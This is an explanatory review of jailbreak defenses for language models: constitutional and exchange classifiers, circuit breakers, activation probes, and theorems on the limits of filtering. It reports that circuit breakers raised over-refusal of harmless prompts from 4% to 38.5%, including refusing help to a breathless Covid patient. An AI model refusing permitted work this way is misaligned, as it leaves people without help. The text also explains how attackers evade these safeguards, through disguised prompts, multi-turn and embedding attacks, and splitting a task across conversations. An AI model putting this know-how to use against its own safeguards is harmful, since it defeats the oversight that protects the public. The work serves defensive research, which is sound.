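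Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, measured how vulnerable the two-classifier design was. Testers again tried to get answers to eight questions, each with at least half the detail of an unguarded answer. The team called an attack a high-risk vulnerability if it succeeded on more than five questions, a definition that includes some of the partial jailbreaks that concerned Willison. The testers found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries. Four worked on all eight questions, and the testers reported that these took an average of 27 hours to find.

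The two classifiers judged the input and the output separately, but the harm in an exchange is sometimes clear only when the request and the answer are read together. An attacker could therefore spread the harmful meaning across both, so that neither classifier received enough of it to flag. This failure came from a particular design, which Anthropic could change, rather than from the limits theorists have proved on what filters in general can catch.

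The replacement, called an exchange classifier, first reads the prompt alone, then reads the model's answer together with the prompt as the answer is generated. Cunningham and colleagues did not need to train it specially, because their existing input classifier also worked well in this role. They later reduced the computation the system needed by having a small exchange classifier check every conversation and pass only the suspicious ones, about 10%, to a larger classifier.

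| System | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Queries by testers | Vulnerabilities per 100,000 queries | Real traffic refused | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 1.9 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.9 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two exchange classifiers in sequence | 5 | 569,000 | 0.9 | 0.036% | 28 |

Testers found vulnerabilities in the exchange classifier at half the old system's rate. It also refused less real traffic, but used about 50% more computation. The evidence for a lower vulnerability rate is weak. At the old rate, testers would have found about four vulnerabilities in 226,000 queries, so finding two could easily be luck. The two-stage system's results add some support, since testers found five vulnerabilities and would have found about eleven at the old rate, but they worked with different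 rewards and some new questions.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from reading the prompt and output together. The exchange classifier was a larger model than the output classifier it replaced, which is why it needed more compute, and Sharma and colleagues had found that larger classifiers are more robust. To separate the two effects, the team would have had to test a larger output classifier without access to the prompt.

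Still, developers diagnosed and repaired this weakness without an account of the protected model's internals. Testers discovered it by attacking from outside. Anthropic attributed it to the information each classifier received, and fixed it by giving one classifier the information it had lacked. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, Anthropic's shorter account of the same work, also traces part of the problem to judging inputs and outputs separately.

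Amodei's argument that outsiders can find jailbreaks only by trial and error is partly right about this episode, since the testers found these jailbreaks that way. But the attacks had a common cause, and by addressing it Anthropic could also make related attacks harder, including ones nobody had tried. The company could not learn this way how many other weaknesses remained.

Cunningham and colleagues report that no participant in their reward program found a jailbreak that got fully detailed answers to every question from the two-stage system. But experts outside the program found universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and a great deal of effort. Anthropic's next version added a probe on the protected model's activations, so it no longer relied on text alone.

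Defenders had also hoped that any attack that evaded the classifiers would make the model's answers much worse. Cunningham and colleagues tested two attacks on Claude Opus 4. Its score on a set of graduate-level science questions fell from 74% to 49% with one and to 32% with the other. They warned that attackers could probably find methods that reduced performance less. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) later reported one that got at least 92% of its queries past Anthropic's deployed exchange classifier while reducing the model's capability by less than 5%.

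Automation also makes hours of human testing a less reliable measure of robustness. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* reported that an automated attacker had matched or beaten the best human submission to the company's reward program in all 24 combinations of eight questions and three generations of its production classifiers for biological weapons. The automated attacker took 24 to 48 hours, while the human program had run for weeks to months. Anthropic can use such a tool to find weaknesses before anyone else does, but attackers who build something similar will not need the 100 hours a person spent finding the one universal jailbreak for the first exchange classifier.

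## Theoretical arguments that outside filters cannot be enough

The failure of one filter doesn't show that a better one would fail too. Some researchers have therefore looked for reasons why every filter of a certain kind must have gaps, or why nobody could be sure that a filter had none.

### Filters less capable than the model

In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) argued for safety-capability parity, the principle that safeguards should be as sophisticated as the model they protect. They reasoned that refusal training leaves gaps because a model can interpret requests in some forms that its safety training never covered. Attackers can search for such requests, and a less capable filter will miss some of them because it cannot interpret them. As models improve, these gaps multiply unless the safeguards improve too.

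As part of their evidence, they gave two OpenAI models from 2023 a set of 32 harmful requests, in a form that GPT-4 could read but the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo usually could not. GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 34% of them, and GPT-3.5 Turbo to 3%. The weaker model was safer here mainly because it couldn't read the requests, which would also have made it a poor filter for GPT-4.

A developer can answer this argument with a sufficiently capable filter, without understanding how the model works inside. Anthropic did this with its prototype classifiers, which were copies of the model they protected. Most developers choose smaller filters, because a filter has to accept or reject text quickly. *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (2026) points out that such a filter cannot follow the long chains of reasoning that the model may go through. In Anthropic's two-stage system,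 a small exchange classifier decides which conversations a larger one sees, so a request that only the larger one would understand may never reach it.

Equal capability does not guarantee that a filter will catch disguised requests. GPT-4 could read them and still answered many, because its safety training had not prepared it for them. A filter copied from a model can have the same gap, since its training examples are limited too. Wei and colleagues therefore wrote only that parity "may be necessary". A filter does have the advantage that it only has to judge requests. A chatbot is trained both to follow instructions and to refuse some of them, and Wei and colleagues attribute many jailbreaks to the conflict between these goals.

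A probe on the model's own activations takes less compute than a separate filter as capable as the model. The model has to process the meaning of a request before it can answer, and the probe uses the result instead of repeating that computation. This requires access to the activations, but not an explanation of them. The method fails if the activations for a disguised request differ too much from those for a plain one, and only experiments can show how often that happens.

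A theorem published in 2025 shows that a harmful request can be hidden in text that looks ordinary. In principle, this defeats another, simpler reply to the parity argument, which is that a filter could block everything it cannot decode. Such a filter might cause few false refusals, since most people write in plain language, but it would miss requests hidden in this way.

### The filtering theorem

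*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that a filter with far less computing power than the model cannot reliably catch harmful prompts for every possible model. The proof involves a model *M*, which takes about *t* steps to produce each token, and a program *G*, which writes a wide variety of innocent prompts. The filter must accept nearly all of *G*'s prompts, since otherwise it could succeed by blocking everything.

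The theorem states that there is then an altered model *M*′, not much slower than *M*, and a program *G*′ that hides harmful requests in prompts, with three properties:

- When *M*′ receives a prompt with a hidden request, it answers almost exactly as *M* would have answered the request itself.
- On nearly all innocent prompts, *M*′ behaves just like *M*.
- No filter that takes far fewer than *t*^*ε* steps can do much better than guessing at whether a prompt came from *G* or *G*′. Here *ε* is a fixed number between 0 and 1.

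The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, which are puzzles that can be made quickly but take a known amount of time to solve, even with many computers working at once. Rivest, Shamir and Wagner proposed the standard example in 1996. The solver has to find the remainder when *r*^(2^*t*) is divided by *n*, where *n* is the product of two secret prime numbers, *p* and *q*. The only known way is to start with *r* and square it *t* times, dividing by *n* and keeping the remainder at each step. Extra computers don't help, because each squaring needs the previous result. The puzzle's maker knows the primes, so they can first replace 2^*t* with its remainder after division by (*p* − 1)(*q* − 1), a much smaller exponent.

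Suppose *p* = 7, *q* = 11, *r* = 2 and *t* = 10. A solver squares ten times and gets 16. The maker divides 2^10, or 1,024, by 60, gets a remainder of 4, and calculates 2^4 = 16 directly. Real puzzles use much larger primes and many more squarings. Nobody has proved that solvers have no shortcut, but decades of experience in cryptography support that assumption.

A language model picks each token partly at random. *G*′ hides a request by replacing the random numbers behind those choices with a puzzle and an encrypted request that the puzzle's solution unlocks. Both look random to anyone who hasn't solved the puzzle, so the text looks like any other text from *G*. *M*′ can recover the numbers from the text, and it has enough time to solve the puzzle and decrypt the request. If a much faster filter could recognize these prompts, it could also distinguish the puzzle from random numbers, which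 the assumption rules out.

Ball and colleagues' second theorem covers filters on the model's answers and holds even when the filter has more computing power than the model. It relies on a measure of harm that neither the model nor the filter can calculate, such as what eventually happens when someone carries out a plan. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) explains that the filter must be unable to calculate the measure because otherwise the measure would itself be a filter. The result therefore matters less for plainly written weapons instructions, which an expert can recognize by reading them, than for something like Ball and colleagues' example of a cost-cutting plan that subtly recommends excluding certain clients.

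### From the theorem to real filters

*M*′ is an artificial model, built to look for hidden requests and obey them. Ball and colleagues think one such example is enough, because an outside body that imposes a filter without seeing inside the model needs a filter that works for every model. However, in *Lecture 18*, their notes on a lecture Gluch gave at MIT, Marinov and Fitzgerald (2026) write that the theorem does not show that an arbitrary deployed model can be jailbroken.

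Real models do resemble *M*′ in that they often follow instructions that take some work to decipher. The later conference version of the paper, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026), includes a test with 1,097 jailbreak prompts. Disguising the prompts raised the share that got past Llama Guard, a filter made by Meta, from 34% to as much as 88%. Fairoze and colleagues (2025) also drew on the theorem to develop an attack that worked against several commercial chatbots. Ball and colleagues describe those chatbots as having safeguards within the model, so the attack suggests that moving a safeguard inside does not solve the problem by itself.

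The theorem also requires the filter to use far less computation than the model. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) overstated the result by reporting that jailbreaks will always exist if safety gets fewer computational resources than capability. If *ε* were one half and the model took a trillion steps, the theorem would cover filters that took far fewer than a million steps, but not one that took a quarter of a trillion. Anthropic's usable classifiers of early 2025 added about 24% to the model's computation, so the theorem may not apply to them. However, only steps that have to happen one after another count, so a model that reasons at length before answering can have a bigger advantage over a filter that reads the prompt once than their sizes suggest.

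The theorem doesn't cover a filter as powerful as the model. Marinov and Fitzgerald explain that people could use such a filter in place of the untrusted model, and that making the filter safe would be as hard as making the model safe. These are reasons to doubt that the filter would be worth building, but they don't show that it would fail. Using a second copy of the model as the filter would force an attacker to fool both copies, although one prompt may well fool two models that are so alike.

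Gluch told Quanta Magazine that the team had begun by asking whether people can align models from outside "without understanding how they work inside", and that the answer was no. The paper concludes more narrowly that filtering requires about as much computation as the model uses, and access to the model's design and weights. Even this goes further than the theorem about prompts, which distinguishes filters only by how long they run and whose proof does not depend on whether anyone can explain the model.

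The artificial model *M*′ illustrates how a defense might use access to a model's internals without fully understanding them. *M*′ has to decipher a hidden request before obeying it, so at that point the plain request exists inside the model. A small monitor that read the right place could catch it with little computation. A probe trained on enough examples might find that place without anyone understanding the rest of the model.

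### Proofs that cover every input

The mathematical limits on filters and verification leave room for some guarantees. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) argues that the limits on verification make a general procedure for certifying AI systems in open-ended use unlikely, but that some restricted systems and properties may be easy to verify. A developer might therefore hope to prove that a particular model resists jailbreaks, and some researchers think such a proof would need an explanation of how the model works.

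Testers can try only a sample of prompts, while attackers search for any that make the model fail. If a million randomly chosen prompts produce no failure, testers can be about 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3 in a million. But a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^50 different ten-token prompts, so as many as 3 × 10^44 of them could still fail. Only a proof could cover every prompt, and there are too many to check one by one. An explanation of how the model works might shorten the proof by showing that whole groups of prompts must lead to the same behavior.

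*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proves lower limits on the accuracy of 151 tiny transformers, the type of network behind chatbots. Each had learned to read four numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. This task has only 64^4, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, so the researchers could compare their proofs with a complete check. By studying the weights, they found that the networks give each number about 3.4 times as much attention as they would give a number one smaller, then copy the number that gets the most attention. They used this explanation to construct the proofs.

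| Proof | Knowledge of the network used | Arithmetic operations | Average accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check every input | None | 2^47 (about 140 trillion) | 99.92% |
| Check simplified inputs | How the calculation divides into three paths, and which parts matter | 2^25 (about 34 million) | 95.31% |
| Best of the shorter proofs | The whole explanation | 2^21 (about 2 million) | 70.2% |

The second proof relies on the fact that if one of these networks is right about certain simpler inputs, with at most three different numbers in them, it must also be right about the more complicated ones. This proof took about 4 million times less computation than checking everything, and it weakened the guarantee by less than five percentage points. The shorter proofs weakened it much more because the explanation left out small irregularities in the weights, and a proof has to assume that anything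 unexplained does as much damage as it can. Among proofs of the same type, the guarantee tended to be stronger for networks that fitted the explanation more closely.

These results support the claim that explanations can shorten proofs, but they guarantee only average accuracy over all inputs, which is not enough to stop jailbreaks. A guarantee of 95.31% accuracy leaves up to 787,000 inputs on which the network might be wrong, and an attacker needs only one. The task also had an exact definition of a correct answer, as proofs about ordinary software do, but nobody has written an exact definition of a harmful answer. Goldwasser, a co-author of the filtering theorem, made a similar complaint when she told Quanta Magazine "I don't even know what that means" about the goal of aligning AI with human values.

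Proofs are also much harder to extend to larger networks. The 151 networks had a single layer and lacked several standard components of a chatbot. In a deeper network, small unexplained errors in one layer feed into the next, and if the proof assumes the worst at every step, the guarantee soon becomes worthless. Gross and colleagues ran into this problem even with one layer, when they simplified several weight matrices separately. They suggest that future work could estimate what typically happens instead of assuming the worst. That might work for large models, but it would give up protection against someone who searches for unusual inputs. *Evaluating Explanations* presents compact proofs mainly as a way to grade explanations, a more modest use than certifying a commercial model.

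Some proofs don't require an explanation of how the network works inside. The complete check in the table is one example. Researchers have also used only a network's general design to prove that it resists small changes to particular inputs. This second kind of proof suits altered photographs in image classification better than jailbreaks, because a jailbreak prompt can take any form.

### Harmless questions with a harmful purpose

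Even a perfectly understood model could help someone do harm. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues point out in *LLM Censorship* (2023) that a user can divide a harmful task into questions that are harmless on their own, ask them in separate conversations and combine the answers. For instance, every function in a malicious program may be common in ordinary software, so a filter that judges each answer correctly will let them all through.

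Glukhov and colleagues did not consider defenses that read a model's internal representations, but those defenses would face the same problem. The questions are dangerous because of the user's purpose and the other questions, and the model has no information about either while it answers a single question. Even an accurate reading of its internals would therefore show only a harmless question.

Even a filter that allowed only two different answers could leak any text one bit at a time if nothing blocked the questions. At eight bits per character, a page of 2,000 characters would take 16,000 replies. A provider that monitors usage could easily notice that many replies, but would have more trouble noticing a task split into five ordinary questions, especially if the user spread them over several accounts or several companies' models.

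To use this method, a person has to know how to divide the task and combine the answers. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that if the pieces are too small, the answers contain nothing new, since someone who asks for single letters must already know what they spell. Splitting is therefore more useful to people with some expertise than to the novices Anthropic's filters were mainly designed to stop. Because no filter can remove the problem entirely, Glukhov and colleagues recommend borrowing methods from computer security, such as monitoring users and controlling what each one can access.

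## Circuit breakers: changing internal representations without explaining them

A defender with access to a model's activations can change them as well as read them. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) trained models to represent harmful material differently, so that they could no longer use it to write a harmful answer. When a model with circuit breakers starts a harmful answer, its output usually turns into gibberish.

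### The rerouting and retain losses

The training uses two sets of text. One contains harmful requests and answers, written by a language model without safety training. The other contains text that the model should process as before, including ordinary conversations, harmless requests that sound dangerous and, for Llama 3, examples of refusals.

Llama 3 already refuses most harmful requests, so a plain request may not produce the activations that lead to a harmful answer. Zou and colleagues therefore removed the requests from some examples and kept only the answers. Adding these examples cut the average attack success rate from 5.8% to 2.5%.

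Training compares two copies of the model as they read the same text. One copy stays frozen, and the other has a small set of extra weights, called an adapter, which training adjusts. For a harmful text, let *h* be the frozen copy's activations at a chosen layer and *h*′ the trained copy's activations at the same layer. The rerouting loss is

*L*_reroute = max(0, cos(*h*, *h*′)), where cos(*h*, *h*′) = (*h* · *h*′) / (|*h*| |*h*′|).

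To get *h* · *h*′, the program multiplies the matching numbers in the two lists and adds up the results. |*h*| is the length of *h*. The cosine is 1 if *h* and *h*′ point in the same direction, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Training pushes *h*′ away from *h* until the two are perpendicular, and the max stops it from pushing further.

For a harmless text, let *b* and *b*′ be the activations of the frozen and trained copies. The retain loss is the distance between them:

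*L*_retain = |*b* − *b*′|.

At step *t* of *T*, the total loss is

*L* = *α*(1 − *t*/2*T*) · *L*_reroute + *α*(*t*/2*T*) · *L*_retain,

where *α* is a constant that Zou and colleagues set to 10 for Llama 3. Early steps mostly disrupt harmful representations, and later steps put more weight on preserving harmless ones.

Suppose a layer had only two activations, and a harmful text gave *h* = (3, 4) and *h*′ = (4, 3). Then *h* · *h*′ is 24 and both vectors have length 5, so the rerouting loss is 24/(5 × 5) = 0.96. If a harmless text gave *b* = (1, 2) and *b*′ = (1.3, 2.4), the retain loss would be the distance between them, 0.5. Halfway through training, the two losses have weights of 7.5 and 2.5, so the total would be 7.5 × 0.96 + 2.5 × 0.5 = 8.45. If training turned *h*′ to (4, −3), which is perpendicular to *h*, the rerouting loss would fall to 0 and the total to 1.25.

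In Llama 3 8B, each layer has 4,096 activations per token, so there are many perpendicular directions, and the loss does not favor any of them. Zou and colleagues applied the loss at layers 10 and 20. Training took 150 steps and about 20 minutes on one AI chip.

### One change instead of many patches

Adversarial training teaches a model to resist particular attacks, so attackers can look for others. Zou and colleagues reasoned that every successful jailbreak must make the model produce a harmful answer, and that the representation behind the answer does not depend on the attack. Changing that representation should therefore stop even attacks that nobody has thought of. Developers would need examples of the harmful answers they want to prevent, but not every prompt that might lead to them. An answer also takes many steps to write, which gives the defense many chances to interrupt it.

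Developers can do all this without knowing what the activations mean or which parts of the model produce them. They label texts as harmful or harmless, and training finds weights that move the activations. Zou and colleagues chose the loss largely by experiment, rejecting alternatives that failed to train or gave worse results. They checked afterwards that the activations changed sharply when the model read the opening of a harmful answer. This confirmed that the training had its intended effect, but did not explain how the original model produces harmful answers.

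Circuit breakers work with a model's activations without interpreting them. Despite their name, they do not rely on finding circuits, the groups of connected parts that interpretability researchers trace. They are an example of representation engineering, which Hendrycks and Hiscott later recommended over mechanistic interpretability. Hendrycks had helped develop circuit breakers.

### The original results

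Zou and colleagues tested two small open-weight models on HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests and attacks. The average success rates below cover plain requests and nine kinds of attack. The team didn't train on any of these attacks, but fixed attacks from HarmBench helped them choose some of the training settings.

| Model | Average attack success | Most successful attack | Conversation score (out of 10) | Harmless conversations refused |
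|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 38.1% | 91.2% | 8.05 | 2.2% |
| Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers | 3.8% | 9.6% | 8.00 | 6.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 76.7% | 95.0% | 7.60 | 2.0% |
| Mistral 7B with adversarial training (R2D2) | 31.7% | 68.7% | 6.00 | 10.6% |
| Mistral 7B with circuit breakers | 9.8% | 23.3% | 7.53 | 3.4% |

Circuit breakers protected models better than adversarial training and did less damage to their ordinary abilities. In a model that accepts images, they cut the success rate of attacks through altered pictures from 91.0% to 14.3%. Cygnet, a version of Llama 3 that combined circuit breakers with other changes to its representations, had an average attack success rate of 0.8%.

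Zou and colleagues also trained probes on the same examples and used them to stop harmful answers. They set the probes' thresholds so that the model refused about as many harmless conversations as it did with circuit breakers. On Llama 3, the average attack success rate in five tests was 9.0% with a linear probe, 6.8% with a small neural network probe, and 3.1% with circuit breakers. None of the attacks targeted the probes, so attacks designed to evade them might have succeeded more often. Both defenses use activations without interpreting them, so the comparison cannot show whether understanding helps.

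### False refusals and stronger attacks

Thompson and Sklar soon found greater interference with harmless use, which they reported in a 2024 post, *Breaking Circuit Breakers*. On OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts designed to sound suspicious, Llama 3 refused 4% of prompts without circuit breakers and 38.5% with them. In the LessWrong discussion of the post, one contributor described a refusal to help someone with Covid who could barely breathe and wanted treatment "without breaking the law". Another replied that the model was not simply reacting to a list of terms, because it also recognized harmful requests with no obvious warning words.

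These refusals make the robustness results harder to interpret, because part of the improvement may have come from a stricter standard for which requests are acceptable.

The models also did much worse against stronger attacks. Zou and colleagues had tested an attack on the input embeddings, which succeeded 9.6% of the time against Llama 3 and 15.7% against Mistral. According to *Revisiting JBShield* (2026), Schwinn and Geisler modified this attack and reached a 100% success rate against both models. The attack requires access to the weights, but Nasr and colleagues also reached 100% on HarmBench with an adaptive attack that worked through text. They checked its successes by hand.

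A successful attack may still produce a poor answer. *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning* (Simko, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that scored well against circuit breakers with an automated judge, although many of the answers degenerated into stuttering and were mostly unusable. The success rate of such attacks overstates how much they help the attacker.

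### Human testers and longer conversations

In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) had experienced testers attack defended models through an ordinary chat interface. Up to three people tried each of 240 harmful requests, spending at most 30 minutes each. The testers succeeded on 51.7% of the requests against Llama 3 with circuit breakers. Six automated attacks succeeded on 8.3%, counting a request if any of the six worked. Against Cygnet, the testers succeeded 70.4% of the time, while Zou and colleagues had reported 0% for every text attack they tried on it.

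The test changed two things at once, replacing programs with people and allowing several turns of conversation instead of one. About 92% of the successful human jailbreaks took more than one turn. Circuit breakers still held up better than the other three defenses tested. One of those was latent adversarial training, where people succeeded on 75.4% of requests. Successful attacks on the circuit-breaker model took an average of 14 minutes, so a skilled attacker did not need much effort to get past the defense.

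Cygnet did somewhat better in public testing. Gray Swan (2024), the AI security company where Zou and several colleagues worked, held a contest in which 631 participants made 100,000 jailbreak attempts against 25 models. Participants broke most of the models within an hour but took considerably longer to break the Cygnet models. This suggests that Cygnet made attacks harder, though it did not stop skilled attackers.

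In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025) automated a multi-turn attack to separate the effect of longer conversations from that of human ingenuity. The attack succeeded 54.2% of the time against Llama 3 with circuit breakers and 64.2% without them, so the defense made little difference.

To find out why, they trained a classifier on the model's activations, using Zou and colleagues' harmful and harmless examples. It correctly classified 99.9% of the activations from single-turn examples it had not seen. But it labeled most of the activations from harmful answers in five successful multi-turn jailbreaks harmless. When they replaced the earlier conversation with a direct request and kept the answer word for word, the classifier labeled many more activations harmful.

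This is evidence against the assumption that a harmful answer has the same representation whatever the attack. The model's representation of the answer depended on the conversation before it, and training had changed only the representations that occurred in the training examples. Putting the whole conversation into a single prompt gave nearly the same result, so the context seems to matter more than the number of turns. Bullwinkel and colleagues caution that their classifier may have detected a difference between the two kinds of text other than harmfulness. They also studied only one type of multi-turn attack.

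### Successors in 2025 and 2026

Simko and colleagues identified two gaps in the original losses. The rerouting loss moves each harmful representation away from its old position, but it doesn't keep the new position away from harmless representations or bring the new harmful representations together. In the two-dimensional example, training could turn a harmful representation to (4, −3) even if a harmless text already had nearly the same activations. For harmful texts, Simko and colleagues instead used the loss

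max(0, *d*(*h*′, *m*) − *d*(*h*′, *h*) + *k*),

where *d* is a measure of distance, *m* is the average of the new harmful representations and *k* is a fixed margin. The loss reaches zero only when *h*′ is closer to *m* than to its old position *h* by at least *k*. A similar loss keeps harmless representations near their old positions and away from *m*.

They also trained a small network to attack the model from inside by producing harmful representations that resembled harmless ones, much as in latent adversarial training. Compared with earlier defenses of this type, their method cut the success rate of embedding attacks on Llama 3 8B from 29% to 5%, and that of a strong text attack from 14% to 0%. *Representation Bending for Large Language Model Safety* (2025) describes a method that moves unsafe representations away from their old positions and toward safe ones, and reports reductions in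 attack success of up to 95%.

Later work has continued to find limits. *Revisiting JBShield* broke another representation-based defense, then rebuilt it, and treats adaptive testing as a requirement for any new one. *NeuroArmor* (2026) compares a prompt's representation with those of safe variants of the same prompt and intervenes when they differ too much. Borderline harmless prompts remained difficult in its own tests, and it calls for broader testing before anyone claims the method is robust in deployment.

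Rerouting also appears to block a harmful ability without removing it. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) studied models that showed an ability only when the prompt contained a password. Editing the activations recovered 99% of the hidden ability from an ordinary locked model, but none once rerouting was added. Further training recovered at most 19%. However, removing the adapter undid the rerouting, and the original edit then worked. Rerouting can therefore be hard to get around while it is in place, but it does not make a model safe from someone who can remove it.

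### Understanding, training data or evaluation?

Weak evaluation explains why the original results looked so good, but not why the models were vulnerable. Schwinn and Geisler broke the same models that Zou and colleagues had released, so the models were already vulnerable when the first embedding attack succeeded only 9.6% of the time.

There is better evidence that narrow training data contributed to the failures. When Zou and colleagues trained a separate model on each of six categories of harm, each model's resistance depended largely on how close the tested category was to its training examples. They also limited their claims to single-turn conversations, and later tests found a large gap in the defense in longer ones. Nasr and colleagues blame training on fixed examples. Here the examples were harmful answers rather than known jailbreaks, but the training still did not search for new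 representations that would evade the defense.

More varied conversations alone might not have fixed the problem, because the embedding attacks succeeded without a long conversation. Simko and colleagues changed both the examples and the loss, so their improvements don't show how much the data mattered. A clearer test would keep the original losses and add only multi-turn examples, then measure resistance to new multi-turn attacks.

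The defense rested on a mistaken assumption about the model's internals, so a lack of understanding mattered in at least one respect. Zou and colleagues could have found the mistake by comparing the model's activations for the same harmful answer after different conversations, as Bullwinkel and colleagues later did. That check requires access to activations and a simple classifier, but no causal account of how the model produces the answer.

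These studies did not test whether a causal account would have led to a stronger defense. Zou and colleagues suggested testing this by moving harmful representations toward the refusal direction instead of merely away from their original direction, but left that experiment to future work.

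## Activation probes: reading internal states in Claude and Gemini

Unlike circuit breakers, which change a model's activations, a probe only reads them to judge whether a conversation is harmful. This takes very little extra computation. In January 2026, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each published an account of how they had made probes practical for their commercial models. Both compared probes with classifiers that use only text, so their results help show what a defender gains from access to a model's internals without understanding how they work.

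Anthropic had tried the idea in 2025. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues trained probes on an earlier Claude model with about 70,000 prompts, half of them requests for help with biological weapons. Their best linear probes detected harmful prompts about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the model's size. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues then built a probe into Constitutional Classifiers++, the system that had replaced separate input and output filters with exchange classifiers.

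### How the Claude probe scores an answer

After each token, the probe takes the activations from every layer of the model, multiplies each one by a learned weight and adds up the results. If *a*ₜ is the full list of activations at token *t*, the score is

*z*ₜ = *w* · *a*ₜ + *b*,

where training sets the weights *w* and the constant *b*. The score becomes an estimated probability that the exchange is harmful:

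*p*ₜ = σ(*z*ₜ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*ₜ)).

A score of 0 means 50%, a score of 4 means about 98%, and a score of −4 means about 2%.

The probe requires very little computation compared with a language model. A model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations in each has 188,416 activations per token. The probe performs one multiplication and one addition for each, or about 377,000 operations. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues compare this with a separate classifier, a small language model with 4 billion weights, which performs about 8 billion operations per token. That is about 21,000 times as many as the probe performs.

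Scores for single tokens are noisy, and one stray high score could stop a harmless answer. The training therefore uses the average score over the last 16 tokens:

*z̄*ₜ = (*z*ₜ + *z*ₜ₋₁ + … + *z*ₜ₋₁₅) / 16.

If 15 tokens score −4 and one scores 8, the average is −3.25, which gives a probability of harm of about 4%, whereas the high-scoring token alone would give more than 99.9%. A 16-token window worked best in the team's tests, and much shorter or much longer windows let more attacks through. In use, the system instead keeps a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, because it then has to store only one number between tokens.

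### Why a harmless opening needs a different loss

The training labels describe whole exchanges, but the probe has to give a score while the model is still writing. Suppose two exchanges open with the same harmless paragraph about laboratory safety, then one stays harmless and the other explains how to make a nerve agent. An ordinary loss weights every token equally, so it trains the probe to score the shared paragraph as harmless in the first exchange and harmful in the second. The probe would end up scoring the paragraph at 50%, even though it is harmless.

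Cunningham, Wei and colleagues avoid this by giving the most suspicious tokens the most weight. The loss for an exchange with label *y* is

Σ *w*ₜ · *L*(*y*, σ(*z̄*ₜ)), with *w*ₜ = e^(*z̄*ₜ/*τ*) / Σₛ e^(*z̄*ₛ/*τ*).

Here *L* is the usual penalty for a wrong probability, and *w*ₜ is the weight on token *t*, not one of the probe's own weights *w*. The constant *τ*, which the team set to 1, controls how strongly the loss concentrates on the highest scores.

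For example, a harmful exchange might have only two scores, −4 for the opening and 4 for the harmful part. Because the exchange is labeled harmful, the penalty is about 4.02 for the opening and 0.02 for the harmful part. If the two penalties were averaged equally, the loss would be 2.02, and training would push the opening's score up. With the weights, the opening counts for only 0.03% of the total and the loss is about 0.02, so the probe can score the opening as harmless with almost no penalty.

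In a harmless exchange, the same weighting penalizes false alarms heavily. If one part scores 4 and the rest −4, nearly all the weight falls on the false alarm and the loss is about 4. This penalty suits a system in which a single alarm stops the whole answer. The method used for this problem in the 2025 classifiers, gradually replacing each estimate with the highest one so far, worked less well when the team tried it on probes.

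### The cascade

The final system, which the team built for Claude Sonnet 4.5, has two stages. The probe scores every exchange as the model writes, and when the score passes a threshold, an exchange classifier built from the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 examines the exchange too. The system then combines the two scores:

*z*_final = 0.55 · *z*_probe + 0.45 · *z*_classifier.

If the probe's score is 2 and the classifier's is −1, the combined score is 0.65, so a fairly suspicious probe score can outweigh a mildly reassuring classifier score. The first stage only passes exchanges on, so it can raise many false alarms without refusing anyone. In a trial from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, the system ran in the background on real traffic. The probe passed on about 5.5% of that traffic, and the whole system flagged 0.05%.

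The larger classifier therefore runs on only about one exchange in eighteen, which accounts for most of the reduction in computation. The system needed about 40 times less computation than the single exchange classifier and 8 times less than the earlier two-stage system, whose first stage was a small language model. Anthropic puts the added computation at roughly 1% for Claude Opus 4.

The table adds this system to the three earlier ones. A high-risk vulnerability is again an attack that works on more than five of the eight questions. Compute figures are relative to the oldest system, and the 95% intervals come from applying a standard calculation for rare events to the published counts.

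| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Rate per 1,000 queries | 95% interval for the rate | Computing cost | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 in 695,000 | 0.0187 | 0.010 to 0.032 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 in 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.001 to 0.032 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two exchange classifiers in sequence | 5 in 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.003 to 0.021 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
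| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 1 in 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.0001 to 0.028 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

### One vulnerability in 198,000 attempts

Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the system with the probe and made about 198,000 attempts. They found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours, and no jailbreak that got answers to all eight questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives. The team calls this system the most robust of the four. Its rate of high-risk vulnerabilities is the lowest in the table, but that rate is very uncertain because it is based on only one vulnerability.

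Suppose testers find vulnerabilities independently and at a steady rate, and let *μ* be the number they should expect to find in 198,000 attempts. The chance of finding exactly *k* is then given by the Poisson distribution:

e^(−*μ*) · *μ*^*k* / *k*!

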